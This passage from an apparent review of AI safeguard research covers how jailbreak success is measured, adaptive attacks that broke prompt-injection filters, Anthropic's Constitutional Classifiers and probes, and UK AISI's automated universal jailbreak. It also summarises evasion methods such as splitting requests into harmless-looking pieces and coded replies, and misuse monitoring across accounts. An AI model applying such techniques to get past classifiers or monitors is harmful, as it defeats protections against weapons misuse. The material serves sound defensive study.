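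False alarms can also change the shape of a curve. They give every request a minimum apparent success rate, which makes the curve end exponentially, just as a real minimum chance of success would. Halder and colleagues used the open model Mistral 7B as a judge, so its mistakes may have contributed to the switch they observed. But judge errors are a poor explanation for Biroli's rising exponent, because it also appeared with the stricter judge.

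The definition of a successful attack can double the measured success rate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent each of 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times, without changing a word. The attack success rate was 100% when any answer without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success, and 50% when a language model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. Some of the answers were incoherent or had nothing to do with the request.

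Hughes and colleagues read every flagged answer, which kept most false alarms out of their results, but their 2024 rates may be slightly too low. A false alarm could end the search on a request early. When the researchers later overruled it, they counted the request as unbroken, although further tries might have succeeded. This also made some of their curves flatten out misleadingly. The 89% and 93% for GPT-4.1-mini come from automated judges and may be too high.

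## Adaptive attackers and the classifiers that companies deploy

Unlike a Best-of-N attacker, more capable attackers learn from blocked attempts, and they can also read about a defence before they start. They choose a method after the developer has designed, trained and released the classifier. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that most published robustness figures don't reflect this, because they come from old jailbreaks or from general-purpose attacks that nobody adjusted to the defence.

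### Why the attempt to break a defence has to be serious

In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner studied ten methods for detecting images altered to fool a classifier, and showed that an attacker could fool the classifier and the detector at the same time. A year later Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that some image defences seemed strong only because they made gradients useless to the standard attacks, and they broke those defences with adjusted attacks.

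No experiment can show that every possible attack will fail, so the evidence for a defence consists of failed attempts to break it. The strength of that evidence depends on how good the attempts were. If skilled people who know the design spend weeks trying to break it and fail, that is real evidence. Blocking last year's jailbreaks is weaker evidence, because the classifier may have been trained on them, as Young suspected of Qwen3Guard.

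Nasr and colleagues tested 12 recent defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. They used gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search and an online competition with more than 500 human participants, and chose the attack that seemed most promising for each defence. The basic methods already existed, but the team put much more effort into adapting them to the defences.

| Type of defence | Defence | Result of the adaptive attack |
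|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | ASR above 95% for both |
| Extra instructions to the model | RPO | ASR of 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | ASR of 100% |
| Training on known attacks | StruQ | Success in every case tested |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | ASR of 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | ASR above 90% for each |
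| Separate filter | PIGuard | ASR of 71% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Success in every case tested |
| Hidden check | MELON | ASR of 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

In static tests, attacks had succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time, and against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching as little as 1% of the time. The rates in the table can't be used to rank the defenses, because the tests used different benchmarks.

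The four filters are the closest to safeguard classifiers, but they looked for prompt injection, instructions hidden in material a model reads, such as an email, to divert it from its user's task. Many of the injections that got through looked like ordinary office instructions. A request to delete a file is harmless if it comes from the user but an attack if it comes from a stranger, so the text alone may not give a filter enough information. By contrast, detailed instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them.

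Three of the filters were also small models, and the automated attacker received each filter's confidence score as well as its verdict. Companies usually reveal only the verdict. The 90% figures are therefore a poor guide to how often a large private classifier for weapons content would fail. The contrast between static and adaptive results is more broadly relevant.

On a selected subset of the tests, people succeeded in every case and automated search succeeded in 69%. The human figure pools everyone's efforts, so it doesn't mean that a typical participant did better than the search, but the best attacker matters most to a defender.

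Real attackers have limited budgets and can lose their accounts, so a defence that makes attacks expensive may be worth having even if someone can break it. Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether the defences work, not how much effort it takes to break them. Security researchers normally assume an attacker who knows the design and has plenty of computing power. Some defences, such as encryption, do rely on how much computing an attack takes, but breaking them would take more than anyone has. A defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of rented chips doesn't provide comparable protection.

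That is a good answer about cost but a weaker one about bans, because an attacker can't buy permission to keep sending suspicious messages to someone else's system. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic had already tested a classifier system at length against human attackers. Its Constitutional Classifiers, published in January 2025, are named after a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to allow and what to block. For chemical weapons, the list allows explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals. Language models write training examples for each category, and the developers expand the set with translations, paraphrases and known jailbreaks. They use these examples to train an input classifier and an output classifier.

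Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They described the system's architecture to the participants and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

A jailbreak counted as universal if it produced answers to all ten test questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reports described a universal jailbreak. Under a stricter standard, which required detail similar to the unguarded model's, the most successful participant got answers to six of the ten questions across all their reports.

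The attack in one report had seemed to succeed on everything because a software fault let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the answer.

The prototype's biggest problem was refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version focused on chemical weapons, which raised the refusal rate on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. In automated tests, fewer than 5% of jailbreak attempts succeeded, compared with 86% without the classifiers.

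Those tests were harder than a replay of old attacks because they included new jailbreaks and some designed for systems with classifiers. But the human attackers had worked on the prototype, not on this version, so the best evidence of robustness came from a system that was too strict to deploy.

### The second generation

Cunningham and colleagues later tested versions with refusal rates low enough for practical use. Red-teamers, people authorised to look for a system's weaknesses by attacking it, found four universal jailbreaks against the older design, after an average of 27 hours each. The lower refusal rate probably explains part of the difference from the prototype's result, but the questions and the answering model had also changed.

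Some attackers broke a request into harmless-looking pieces to get it past the input classifier. Others got the model to answer in coded language that the output classifier couldn't interpret without the request. These weaknesses led Anthropic to adopt the exchange classifier.

The successor, published in January 2026, also uses a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the answering model's internal activations and turns it into a harmfulness score. The model already computes those activations to write its reply, so the probe adds almost no computation. In an example with Google's Gemma models, a small separate classifier needs about 20,000 times as many calculations per token as a probe. The successor averages the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't block a harmless answer.

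The probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to an exchange classifier. The final score weights the probe and the classifier nearly equally. Combining them is more useful than combining two separate classifiers because their errors overlap less.

The table compares the systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of the eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

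| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Computing cost, older design = 100 | Real traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036 |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050 |

The final system greatly reduces the extra computing required. Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% if applied to traffic for its Claude Opus 4 model.

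The evidence for better robustness is weaker. At the older design's rate, 198,000 queries would reveal 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average. If discoveries were random and independent, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The final system may well be the most robust of the four, but one discovery is too little data to be confident of that.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak against the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of red teaming, but that does not show that none exists. For the version with two classifiers in sequence, no participant in the bounty programme found an attack that got answers to every question in as much detail as an unguarded model would give, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks with substantial effort and automated tools.

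### An automated attack on deployed classifiers

In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, reported that it had automatically found universal jailbreaks against classifiers deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI, using only the classifiers' decisions on whether to block a message.

UK AISI's announcement gives no version number for Anthropic's system, but it mentions more than 3,700 hours of earlier human red teaming with one fully successful attack. That fits the first generation, against which Anthropic has acknowledged one universal jailbreak in a bounty programme, rather than the second, which has a record of no universal jailbreaks in 1,736 hours.

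The newer design was vulnerable too. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested the same attack on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 with 25 harmful biology prompts, and between 92% and 100% of attempts got past Anthropic's latest deployed exchange classifier. So Anthropic's January statement that nobody had found a universal jailbreak against the second generation looks out of date.

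The models also lost less than 5% of their capability under the attack, so defenders can't count on a jailbreak to make a model much less useful to the attacker. Earlier jailbreaks had often done so. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks that disguised both the request and the reply, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other.

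### Monitoring across requests and accounts

UK AISI's attack needed hundreds of thousands of queries to each company's system. The institute ran it on accounts that were exempt from bans, and says that repeated flags would probably have got a standard account banned. Computing and access cost only a few hundred dollars per system. Expertise was a bigger obstacle than money, since a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce the attack even with the institute's help.

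UK AISI doubts that better classifiers alone will stop such attacks. It recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many interactions. Both companies had developed measures against this attack before the institute published its results.

A low false positive rate makes monitoring easier. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges, each independently. A harmless user with 1,000 exchanges then has about a 1.4% chance of three or more flags, while someone searching for a jailbreak may get thousands of flags. In practice, a toxicologist's false flags would come in clusters, so several flags are a reason to investigate an account rather than proof of misuse.

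An attacker can respond to monitoring by spreading queries over many accounts, so the operator also has to look for links between the accounts. Monitoring also helps less against transfer attacks like STACK's, and it may come too late to stop the first harmful answer.

Anthropic now has Claude help detect misuse. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*. After each reply, a short instruction prompts Claude to assess the conversation. Claude reports whether the request may have been harmful, what kind of harm it involved, whether it refused and how urgently a person should review the case. The check takes little extra compute because Claude has already processed the conversation.

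In tests on Claude Fable 5, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the most urgent cases. It wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations, which would be a high rate for automatic blocking but is more tolerable for choosing what to review. The comparison doesn't measure harm that both methods miss, and a jailbreak that misleads Claude while it answers might also mislead its assessment. Still, Anthropic says that since June 2026 the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that its other methods had missed.

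Monitoring over time requires someone to keep the data, which conflicts with the zero data retention that some business customers want. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) proposes storing the data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. Anthropic says some of the misuse it has seen involved stolen business credentials, which are hard to detect without monitoring traffic.

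The service entered public beta in November 2026. It can spot misuse spread across many requests, according to *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026). Customers investigate the alerts themselves (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*). This protects their privacy but makes the outcome depend on how well each customer follows up.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) allows the company to warn users it suspects of a violation, or to limit, suspend or end their access. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a target of January 1, 2027 for a system that can investigate attacks across many users with little or no human involvement, starting with cyberattacks on some of its products.

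### Classifiers on the 2026 models

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent queries on some sensitive topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. That rate is much higher than the 0.05% of traffic that the January system flagged, although a share of sessions isn't directly comparable to a share of single queries.

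Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that by August, Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives. The company still blocked work with both peaceful and harmful uses in fields such as virology and toxicology. A robustness test from June may therefore not describe the safeguards in place in August.

Anthropic also added a classifier after a jailbreak of Fable 5 prompted US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocked that technique "in over 99% of cases". This is useful against people who copy the technique, but it is much weaker evidence of protection against someone who studies the new classifier and changes the attack, which is the gap that Nasr and colleagues describe. Anthropic has since invited security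 researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and has proposed a common framework for rating how serious a jailbreak is.

The most informative recent red-team result comes from Anthropic, which compared its automated red-teaming system with human entries in the bounty programmes it ran on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. Across eight questions and three generations of deployed classifiers, the system beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

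In Nasr and colleagues' tests a year earlier, people had done better than automated search. The targets were different, and Anthropic's summary doesn't report how much harmful detail either side obtained, so the result gives no overall attack success rate. But it weakens the case for treating a bounty programme with few findings as strong evidence of robustness, since a better attacker could find more in two days.

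OpenAI also checks traffic in stages. Cunningham and colleagues describe a fast first classifier that looks for high-risk topics, such as biology, and a second one that uses more compute and runs only when needed. Anthropic's first stage looks for jailbreak attempts instead.

Even a robust classifier protects only the chats it runs on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Attack success rates don't measure mistakes of this kind.

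Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that sophisticated groups continuously test the company's safeguards. It covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks and attempts at biological misuse. The cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and only one, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved the more powerful Fable or Mythos class.

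Anthropic says in its roadmap that it will keep its protections at least as rigorous as those of February 2026, but that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".
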